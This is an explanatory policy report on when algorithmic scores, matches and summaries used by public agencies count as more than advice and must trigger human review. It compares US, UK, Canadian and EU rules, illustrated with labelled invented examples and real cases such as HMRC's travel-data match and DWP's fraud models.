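# When an algorithm's output in a public agency must go to human review, and how conflicting evidence is resolved

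## What an algorithm's output does in an agency's decision

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who receives a benefit, whose claim gets investigated, who may enter a country and whom the police hold. Some of these algorithms are machine-learning models that learn patterns from thousands of old cases. Others apply written rules or compare one database with another. An algorithm's output is the score, flag, match, ranking, summary or recommendation it produces about a particular case. In most agencies, an official still handles the case between the output and the determination, which is the act that settles a person's right, benefit, duty or status.

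An official's involvement does not by itself make a decision a human one. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated if a system gave the officer a score, summary or recommendation, even when the officer makes the final choice. Programs that only apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, fall outside the directive. Other legal systems draw the line elsewhere. In practice, the effect on the person concerned depends on how much follows from the output before anyone has thought about the case.

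### Predictions, matches and summaries

A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is, such as an error in a claim. To make predictions, an agency collects past cases with known outcomes, and a program looks for combinations of features that were associated with bad outcomes. The program then uses the combinations it found to give each new case a numerical score.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the main British welfare benefits, has such a model for Universal Credit advances, which support new claimants until their first regular payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, the model uses live claim data to calculate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines them. DWP mixes control cases into the referrals.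 The model's output can therefore affect how a case is handled even though the employee sees no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral.

A prediction adds no new fact about the claimant. It is an estimate drawn from how often similar-looking claims went wrong before.

A match is a finding that two records or two faces agree, or that they fail to agree where they should. When the details are not identical, the program measures how similar they are, so a match can be weak or strong. Unlike a prediction, a match points to something an official can look up. But reaching a conclusion usually requires a further inference from the match, which can be wrong even when the comparison was correct.

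HMRC, the British tax authority, compared Child Benefit claims with the Home Office's international travel data to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming. Such claims are one of the most common sources of fraud and error in that benefit, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending. The first rollout, from August 2025, began with 23,794 enquiries, according to the NAO. The data included unconfirmed passenger bookings and incomplete records of entry and exit, according to The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC stopped payments to families in Northern Ireland who had flown out of Belfast on holiday and come home through Dublin. Such data can show a departure for someone who never used their booking, or no return for someone who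 came back through Dublin.

Other systems summarise a file without scoring it or recommending a conclusion. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The ministry's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that decision-makers in a pilot got through the transcript 23 minutes faster on average when they had a summary, a saving of 32%. Specialists read every summary before use and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries did not include references to the transcript.

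An attentive reader might notice a wrong statement in a summary, but only someone who reads the transcript will find an omission. The government's position is that every decision-maker reads it. When the tool went into operation in April 2026, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Outside the pilot, checks on the summaries look limited. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, puts the failures at 45 of 203, which would be 22%. The ministry has not published its marking form, so this figure and the pilot's 9% may not measure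 quite the same thing.

### Four degrees of force

An agency can attach very different procedures to the same flag, so the kind of output does not determine its effect on a decision. For example, a hypothetical benefits agency renews each award once a year and runs a model on every renewal. The model has just flagged one for fraud.

| Degree of force | What the procedure attaches to the fraud flag | If no official responds to the flag |
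|---|---|---|
| Information only | The flag appears on the case screen as an advisory output, and the official may consider or ignore it | The renewal goes through as usual |
| Default | Payment stops after 14 days unless an official clears the flag | Payment stops |
| Trigger for mandatory review | An authorised person must finish examining the case before the agency acts on it | The case waits, and the existing payment continues |
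| Determination | The software ends the award and sends the letter | The award has already ended |

*Invented agency, invented rules.*

The right-hand column is the quickest way to tell which degree an agency is using. If a flag stops payment even when no one acts on it, the flag is a default, even if the agency calls it advice in its written policy.

The rows are not ordered by harm. A default can hurt people more than a trigger does, because the consequence takes effect before anyone considers the case, and sometimes no one ever does. HMRC's travel match worked this way. In its first rollout, HMRC suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning, according to NAO's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*. The NAO also credits the rollout with savings of £60 million and notes that HMRC improved the process within two to four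 weeks of the problems emerging. The savings may well have justified the enquiries, but they do not show that HMRC had to suspend payments before it had the answers.

Some defaults are milder. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, describes local councils that use a benefit claimant's risk score to decide what evidence to require. Claimants with low scores provide copies of documents, while those with high scores must provide originals and may get a home visit. The score changes what claimants must do before anyone has decided whether to refuse their claim.

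The same model's output can affect decisions differently for different people. DWP's advances model triggers mandatory review of high-risk requests, but a request that no fraud control flags seems to be approved without human review. In the same public record, DWP writes that a human makes all payment decisions and that some requests "are approved automatically". These statements are hard to reconcile, though automatic approval worries claimants much less than automatic refusal.

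An algorithm's output can also gain more influence in practice than it has on paper. In 2017, Durham's police introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers kept the final decision. They frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement, in which a person formally makes the decision but the output effectively determines it.

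One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The idea comes from research on cockpit crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition, in which people use automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In one experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system and were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience.

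Automation bias does not always occur, however. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands on public organisations' use of algorithmic advice, and found no evidence of it. Some of what looks like automation bias is staff doing what their managers require. When Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers, some local managers discouraged or forbade staff from departing from the result. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff had targets for the volume of debt notices, and many processed the notices without proper review. Training staff to be more sceptical would have done little in either case.

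### Why most people in the top band can be blameless

A score affects a case only after somebody sets a threshold, which is the score at or above which a trigger applies. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, explains that DWP staff review the claimants who score above the threshold. Wherever an agency sets it, there will be false positives, which are cases the algorithm wrongly flags, and false negatives, which are cases it wrongly leaves unflagged.

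The invented agency handles 100,000 renewals a year, and 2,000 of them contain a material overpayment, meaning one big enough to be worth correcting. The base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition the algorithm is meant to detect, is therefore 2%. The algorithm sorts the renewals into three bands by score.

| Band | Renewals | With an overpayment | Without | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
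| A (highest scores) | 2,000 | 700 | 1,300 | 65% |
| B | 8,000 | 700 | 7,300 | 91% |
| C (lowest scores) | 90,000 | 600 | 89,400 | 99% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 98% |

*All figures invented.*

Suppose the agency sets the threshold at the bottom of band A. Its staff review 2,000 cases and find 700 overpayments. The other 1,300 people, 65% of the band, go through a review although they were not overpaid. Another 1,300 overpayments in bands B and C go undetected. If the agency lowers the threshold to include band B, it misses only 600 overpayments, but false positives rise from 1,300 to 8,600.

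This is a reasonably good model. A renewal in band A is 17.5 times as likely to contain an overpayment as the average renewal, and only about 1.3% of people without an overpayment land there. But there are 98,000 such people, so those in band A outnumber the 700 real overpayments there by nearly two to one. A low base rate has this effect on any model that makes mistakes. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the agency would be right in 97.4% of cases (invented figures again) if it treated band A as overpaid and everyone else as correct, but in 98% if it flagged nobody.

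An overpayment may be due to fraud, but it may also occur because the claimant misread a form or the agency entered the wrong figure. The words "fraud flag" on an official's screen therefore imply more than the model's output establishes.

Real systems produce similar proportions. The Guardian reported in June 2024, from official figures, that about two-thirds of the Housing Benefit claims a DWP system had flagged as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people were investigated over legitimate claims, and officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money. DWP had expected close to the reverse after the pilot found that two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

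Agencies do not always publish the numbers outsiders need for this calculation. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. That ratio alone does not reveal how many flagged claimants are honest. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 94% of those flagged would be honest; if 20% were fraudulent, about 42% would be. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament's spending committee in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent. It infers the level from wider fraud statistics.

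A real agency learns which renewals contain an overpayment only from its reviewers. It can't find false negatives unless someone reviews cases the model passed, so DWP also sends its staff a random sample of low-risk requests. DWP counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refuses payment, so a reviewer who was swayed by the flag would make the model look more accurate than it is. Hiding the score from the reviewer helps protect both the claimant and the accuracy measurement from this bias.

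### What the agency has to specify

One of the 2,000 renewals in band A might belong to a woman whose payslips match the income the agency used to calculate her award. The flag and the payslips support different findings, which makes this an evidence conflict. If the agency lets officials resolve the conflict by habit, one will trust the score and ask her to repay, while another will trust the payslips and renew her award.

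To prevent that, the agency has to specify which outputs trigger a mandatory review, at what threshold, and whether her payments continue during the review. It also has to specify how the reviewer resolves conflicting evidence, including what further evidence to seek and who may override the output. Finally, it must specify the contents of the decision record, the stored account of her case. The record should include the input data, the output, the reviewer's name, the evidence, the reasons and the result, in enough detail for a stranger to trace the determination back to the payslips and the score.

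## When the law treats an output as more than advice

An agency's manual does not settle whether a fraud flag is legally only advice, because courts and regulators look at what happens to flagged cases. If officials almost always follow the flag, the law may treat it as the decision itself. The agency may then have to test the model before using it, tell claimants about it, or have a person examine each case before any payment stops.

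The tests differ between countries. The test in American federal policy is whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, while data protection law in Britain and the EU depends on whether a person had a real part in it. Canada's rules apply as soon as a system assists an official, and a separate scale determines when a person must make the final decision.

### One flag, several decisions

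Before applying any of these tests, an agency has to know which decision it is testing. In the invented benefits agency, the flag on the woman's renewal could lead an official to open a review, ask her for bank statements and suspend her payments until they arrive. If the statements show undeclared income, the official might end the award and demand repayment. The flag is the only reason for opening the review, since nobody would have picked out her file without it, but the later decision to end the award may rest entirely on the bank statements.

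An agency that tests only the last of these acts will usually find that its flag is advice. But in HMRC's travel-data rollout, the suspensions, which came earlier, caused the damage.

Opening a review while payments continue has little effect on most people, so it would probably be too minor to count under the British and EU tests. It would count under Canada's, because the Government of Canada lists "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" among its examples of administrative decisions.

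### The United States: what supplies the justification

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of several listed interests. These include civil rights and access to government services.

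OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact. Its list includes deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit, detecting fraudulent use of government services and imposing penalties in benefits cases. A machine-learning fraud flag on a benefit renewal is therefore presumed high-impact. An agency that disagrees must notify its chief AI officer in writing and publish a summary of its determination.

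For high-impact AI, an agency has seven minimum duties:

- Test the system before deployment. If the vendor withholds the model, the agency can send it queries and observe the outputs.
- Complete an impact assessment, with comments from an internal reviewer who did not help develop the system and a signature from whoever accepts the risk.
- Monitor the system in use for changes in performance and for harm.
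- Train the staff who interpret and act on the output.
- Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. A chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot enforce these requirements.

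OMB's definition of AI also leaves a large gap, because it excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Australia's Robodebt scheme applied fixed rules, so an American version would probably not have been subject to any of the seven duties.

Vought does not define "principal basis", but he states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel policy, explained how it reads the phrase in hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". The agency has to identify what actually supplied the justification for the decision.

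Suppose an AI tool recommends rejecting an applicant because she lacks a required year of experience. If an official checks the dates in her application against the requirement and records which entries show the gap, the application justifies the rejection. An official who repeats the tool's reason without checking it may well be right, but only the output supports the decision. Under Kupor's memo, if the official's recorded rationale merely restates the AI's, with no independent check against the application, the output is the principal basis for the decision and the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

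Scores get similar treatment. An official may certify a candidate's score if each part traces to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the candidate's own answers. If nobody can follow how the score was produced, the official can certify only the number. The output is then likely to be a principal basis for the decision, in Kupor's words, "whether or not a human official certifies the result".

Under that reasoning, the invented agency could never use the score to help justify ending an award, because no official can retrace how its model combines features. A reviewer would have to build the case from payslips and bank records instead.

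OPM's position on flags is also useful outside hiring. Before a final job offer, a tool may flag missing documents or inconsistencies, but staff must check any flag that would remove a candidate against the source documents before acting on it. They also may not treat the absence of a flag as a substitute for a required certification. Agencies can easily overlook this second rule. If the invented agency renews 98,000 awards only because the model did not flag them, the model's output has in effect determined those cases too.

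OPM wants agencies to use more AI, however, and its memo reflects that. Kupor opens by warning that agencies may be compromising efficiency by not adopting it, and he concludes that several common uses are generally not high-impact if officials review the record properly. An agency that accepts this conclusion for its own system no longer has to carry out the seven duties, including the testing and monitoring that could reveal whether officials do review the record. Kupor partly addresses this problem. For résumé screening, he makes the exemption depend on checking samples of decisions for accuracy, especially decisions that remove an applicant. His model paperwork also commits the agency to reconsider if an audit shows that the review is not working as documented. Still, the agency is assessing its own system and has a reason to be lenient.

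The memo covers only hiring, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. A benefits agency doesn't have to follow Kupor's reasoning, but it would have trouble explaining why a job applicant deserves an independent look at the record and a benefit claimant does not.

### The United Kingdom: whether a person was really involved

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) added Articles 22A to 22D to the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law. The articles took effect in February 2026 and apply only to decisions that are both solely automated and significant. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one.

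The old rule allowed such decisions only in a few situations. The new articles allow most of them, provided that the agency informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B is stricter about health, ethnicity and other special categories of data. A public agency that relies even partly on such data generally needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. Disability benefit decisions depend on health data, so this restriction will affect many agencies that might want to automate.

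The Act does not list what makes human involvement meaningful. Article 22A adds only that the decision-maker must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can supply more detail through regulations that Parliament approves. For now, the fullest account is the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, updated on 31 March 2026. It has five criteria for the person involved, who should:

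- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so the ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks. If the hypothetical agency let software end all 2,000 flagged awards and had an official examine one in twenty, the 1,900 people whose cases were not examined would still have solely automated decisions, however thorough the other 100 checks were.

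A person must also become involved before the decision takes effect, while it can still be changed. Designing the system or entering the data does not count. This makes a default hard to classify. Under the invented agency's 14-day default, an official will look at some claimants' flags, say on day 10, and decide to leave them in place, but nobody will look at others. Whether a decision is solely automated therefore depends on how busy the agency is that month, even though the written procedure is the same.

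The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is fairly undemanding. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the human resources manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. If the manager only confirms that the data show lateness, the review would not catch a broken clock. Kupor's test has the same weakness when the underlying record is wrong, so both tests are better at detecting an official who did nothing than one who diligently checked bad data.

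An agency might also argue that its system makes no decision, because the ICO excludes software that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts. That argument should fail for HMRC's match, even though the match could be described as a rule to suspend payment when the travel data show a departure and no return. Concluding that a mother has emigrated because one record is missing is a judgement about her, and a shop's card rule involves no such judgement about the customer.

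The ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as legal effects, so DWP's automatic approvals of advance requests appear to be solely automated significant decisions. When many similar decisions affect some people badly and others hardly at all, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organisation can reliably tell the two groups apart.

The rule for the police is narrower and covers only decisions with adverse effects. The police can also withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision falls outside the rules if the process includes an "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so an override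 button that nobody uses would seem to be enough.

### Canada: assistance is enough

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It covers roughly 97 federal institutions. The Government of Canada's examples of systems in scope include those that estimate the probability of fraud in a transaction or match data from several sources for an officer. Fixed rules also count if they replace judgement, so the directive covers systems that M-25-21 leaves out. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit, is excluded by its own statute.

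The directive's official purpose is to make automated decisions transparent, accountable and fair. A British agency has no obligations under Articles 22A to 22D if it can show meaningful human involvement, so it has a motive to claim it. Because the Canadian directive is broader, a department gets no such exemption by adding an officer. It still has to assess the system's impact, test for bias, check data quality and monitor the results. Whether a person must make the final decision depends on a separate rating of the system's impact, from Level I to Level IV.

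The department gets that rating from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, cover topics such as the algorithm, the data and how easily the department could reverse a decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation.

| Level | Share of maximum risk score | Typical effect of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
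|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent and irreversible | A person |

*Effects and final decision-maker as in the 2023 version of the directive.*

At the low-risk end, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that sorts and triages large data sets show a risk score of 30 and a Level I rating. The system could make decisions without direct human involvement.

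The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. An earlier government draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person makes the final decision in higher-impact cases. It added that people must review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override them. This would close a loophole in the 2023 wording, which does not expressly prevent an officer from making the final decision by clicking "accept".

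The scoring could let an agency avoid the requirement for a human decision without meaning to. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose the invented agency's fraud model has a risk score of 95 out of 169, or 56%. That makes it Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the agency earns 62 mitigation points, enough for the deduction, the score drops to about 81, or 48%, and the model becomes Level II. The same deduction would move any risk score from 87 to 99 down to Level II. The agency may have earned its points with audit trails, consultations and a good appeals process. These are worth having, but none of them ensures that a person checks the woman's payslips before her award ends.

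The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions but not for risk questions, because a department that has not found out how its vendor's model treats disabled claimants can end up with a lower rating than one that has.

### The European Union: when a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency will normally need the second exception. The British test is derived from this article, but the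 EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the EU version to cover earlier steps in the decision-making process.

The case, decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-reference company. A woman was refused a loan after a lender received her SCHUFA score, and she asked the company how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

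For a public agency, the ruling matters most when a contractor supplies the score. The contractor could count as making the automated decision, even though it never deals with the claimant and an official signs every letter. The court did not say what percentage of decisions must match the score to meet the "draws strongly" test. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because officials who checked every case would also agree with a very accurate score.

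Austria's courts have applied this reasoning to a public employment service's model, which estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups for support. The data protection authority prohibited the model in 2020. A lower court lifted the ban because advisers made the final decision, but the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in December 2023. Even though advisers were formally free to depart from the estimate, it could still count as more than advice if it determined what they did in practice.

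EU regulators have tried to describe the human involvement that would keep a decision outside Article 22. In its July 2025 guidance, the Dutch authority expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This is more demanding than the ICO's fifth criterion, which concerns the data and factors behind the decision. An assessor following the Dutch guidance would look at the woman's payslips even if the model had not used them. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) advises making oversight more formal and fail-safe as the risk to people rises, while lower-risk uses may justify a lighter approach.

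The Court of Justice went further in a 2022 ruling on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines send to governments. Police units compare these records with databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. The court upheld the EU law behind the practice only if a person reviews each positive match before the authorities take any adverse measure against the passenger. It also barred self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers had rejected at least five out of six automated identifications, a higher error rate than in the invented agency's band A, where 65% of the people were innocent.

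The passenger ruling makes review mandatory, but only for passenger data. A claimant whose benefit stopped because of an automated match could still naturally cite the court's reasoning, which depended on how frequent the errors were and how serious the intrusion was.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including public authorities' use of systems to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment that a person then makes. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A model that scores each claimant for fraud does profile people, so an agency cannot exempt it by calling its flags preparatory.

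Article 14 requires the makers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article generally does not require a person to review every case, so an agency could comply with it and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

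None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under this year's amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as a benefits model and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The GDPR already applies.

### The invented agency's flag under each test

The rows of the table differ only in what the agency does with the same machine-learning fraud flag. Each row concerns the decision to stop or end the woman's award.

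| What the agency does | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | EU (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official decides from the file and may ignore the flag | Presumed high-impact, but the agency can show that the flag is not a principal basis | Not solely automated | Directive applies | Outside Article 22, unless officials draw strongly on the flag |
| Payment stops after 14 days if nobody clears the flag | High-impact | Solely automated if nobody looked in time, but allowed with safeguards | Directive applies; not allowed at Levels III and IV | Within Article 22; the agency needs a law that authorises it |
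| An official must check payslips and bank records and gives reasons drawn from them | Presumed high-impact, but the agency can show that the flag is not a principal basis | Not solely automated | Directive applies; a person makes the final decision | Outside Article 22 |
| An official must sign off and copies the model's reason | High-impact | Probably solely automated | Directive applies; a person formally makes the final decision | Probably within Article 22 |

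*Invented agency. The entries apply the tests described above.*

The bottom two rows both have a mandatory step, an authorised official and a signature, so they would look the same on an organisation chart. Under the American, British and EU tests, whether the output counts as more than advice depends on what the official did with the evidence. The Canadian directive applies in both cases, and under its 2023 wording the copied reason could pass as a human decision.

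The default in the second row has the most varied consequences. A British agency may keep the default if it provides the safeguards and complies with the limits on using health and other sensitive data. An agency in an EU country needs a law that authorizes the default, and a Canadian department with a Level III model must drop it. An American agency that keeps it must carry out the seven minimum practices, but none of these unconditionally requires a person to decide each case first.

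The answers change again if the flag comes from a fixed rule, such as "suspend if reported income differs from tax records by more than 10%". M-25-21 would not apply, and the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't either, because both exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Canada's directive would still apply if the rule replaced an official's judgement, and British and EU data protection law would apply if the suspension was solely automated. Losing payments harms a claimant just as much when a simpler program stops them, so an agency should not base the amount of review on the type of technology.

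### A procedure for classifying an output

An agency can use the following steps to classify an output before deployment, and repeat them once it has real cases to examine.

1. **List the acts that can follow from the output.** For the fraud flag, these are opening a review, asking for documents, suspending payment, ending the award and reclaiming money. Classify each act separately.
2. **Find out what happens if no official responds.** If the act goes ahead anyway, the output is more than advice for that act.
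3. **Assess the effect on the person.** An act that changes a payment, a right or access to a service is significant. If the same act is trivial for some people and serious for others, and the agency cannot reliably tell them apart, treat it as serious for everyone.
4. **Read finished cases with the output hidden.** Take a sample of adverse decisions and cover the score, the flag and any explanation that came with them. If the rest of the file would not justify the decision, the output was its principal basis.
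5. **Compare the agreement rate with the error rate.** In band A, only 700 of the 2,000 flagged renewals contain an overpayment. If officials confirmed 95% of those flags, they would be wrong about at least 1,200 people (invented figures), and the agency could safely conclude that they were following the flag.
6. **Apply the strictest answer.** If an act is significant and the output is its principal basis, or nobody is meaningfully involved, require a person to finish a review before the act takes effect. Then check whether the law allows automation at all.
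7. **Sign and date the classification.** Repeat it when the model, the threshold, the procedure or the staff's workload changes.

The invented agency may therefore use the flag to select renewals for an official to examine, as long as payments continue. It may not suspend, end or reclaim an award based on the flag until the official has finished.

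## Choosing what triggers a review and setting the threshold

The invented agency must finish a review before it stops an award. This rule protects people the agency already suspects, but it doesn't determine which of the 100,000 renewals an official should open. Reviewing all of them at 45 minutes each would take 75,000 hours, or about 50 full-time reviewers. The agency therefore has to write down which conditions trigger a review, including the threshold for the fraud score.

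### What can trigger a review

The most important trigger for human review is a proposed decision against the claimant, and the law often requires review in such cases. This trigger applies whatever the reason for the proposed refusal, so it also covers mistakes caused by fixed rules or by officials. But the review comes late, after someone has already assembled a case against the claimant, and the trigger misses overpayments in awards that the agency is about to renew.

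Reviewing files with high scores can find such overpayments, and it directs staff time to the files most likely to contain them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used high scores this way in child-welfare screening. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a tool to find patterns in applications where officers confirmed misuse, then uses those patterns to pick new applications for verification. The officers who decide the applications do not receive the tool's output directly, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. However, high scores do not help find kinds of error that the agency has never caught.

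A score can be uncertain because it falls in the middle of the range, where the case could go either way, or because it rests on few past cases. The estimate is 17% whether 1 of 6 or 1,000 of 6,000 similar past renewals contained an overpayment, but only the larger sample justifies much confidence in it. An uncertain score is a good reason for review when software would otherwise decide the case, because a person may be able to find the fact that settles it.

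An evidence conflict, such as payslips that contradict a tax record, gives the reviewer something specific to resolve. Conflicts can occur at any score, so using them as a trigger also catches problems in the lowest band. The agency has to define how large a conflict must be to trigger a review, or rounding differences will fill the queue. It might set the threshold at a gap of more than $50 a month in reported income.

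Missing or stale data should trigger a review because a model often produces a score anyway. A low score means little if the income field was blank and the software filled it with an average. For each input, the agency can set how old the data may be and specify what happens when the value is missing. HMRC needed such a rule for its travel data because it treated a missing return flight as evidence of emigration.

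A case unlike the training data presents a related problem. If a change in the law makes foster carers eligible for the benefit, the model will score them by their resemblance to people who are not foster carers. The agency can send a renewal for human review when fewer than, say, 50 past cases share its main features.

Finally, a request from the person affected can trigger a review. A claimant may know that her employer misreported her wages even when nothing in the file suggests it. According to the Government of Canada's assessment, a model in the country's Employment Insurance programme helps close recalculations of old claims that it predicts will change nothing, but officers do the recalculation if the client inquires. Such requests take few resources to honour and are often well informed, but they cannot be the only protection, since people who don't know that a model affected their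 claim have little reason to ask.

### Automating only the favourable outcomes

Many agencies combine these triggers with a rule that software may approve a case but only a person may refuse one. One argument for this rule is that the public budget can absorb a wrongly approved claim more easily than a family can absorb a wrongly refused one. Approvals are also usually most of the work, so an agency can save most of the staff time without automating any refusals.

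Canada's immigration department (IRCC), for example, began using a model for online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and in January 2022 it added one for the rest of the world. The models sort applications and automatically approve eligibility for the straightforward ones. An officer then checks admissibility, including security and criminal background, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the remaining applications individually. As of February 2026, none of IRCC's tools could refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

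The department goes further for some simpler permissions. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives final approval to some applications for electronic travel authorisations without an officer, but refusals still go to a person.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the visa system's official impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment rates the system at Level II. Canada's directive would let software make the final decision at that level, so IRCC's ban on automated refusals is stricter than the directive requires. Officers do not see the triage rules or the system's analysis.

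An officer can still take the lack of an automatic approval as a sign against an application. IRCC teaches officers that such a case need not end in refusal. Most non-routine applications for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada, are approved, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. An agency can check for this risk by sending officers some routine cases without the automatic approval and comparing the refusal rate for those cases with the usual rate.

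The rule also does not account for delay. Routine applicants may get an answer sooner, while everyone else waits for an officer. Reddit users in the study by Das and colleagues discussed official processing times that had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth. The posts do not establish that triage caused the waits, but the impact assessment rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". At the invented agency, waiting is fairly harmless at renewal because payments continue, but a three-month review would be close to a refusal for a new applicant with no income.

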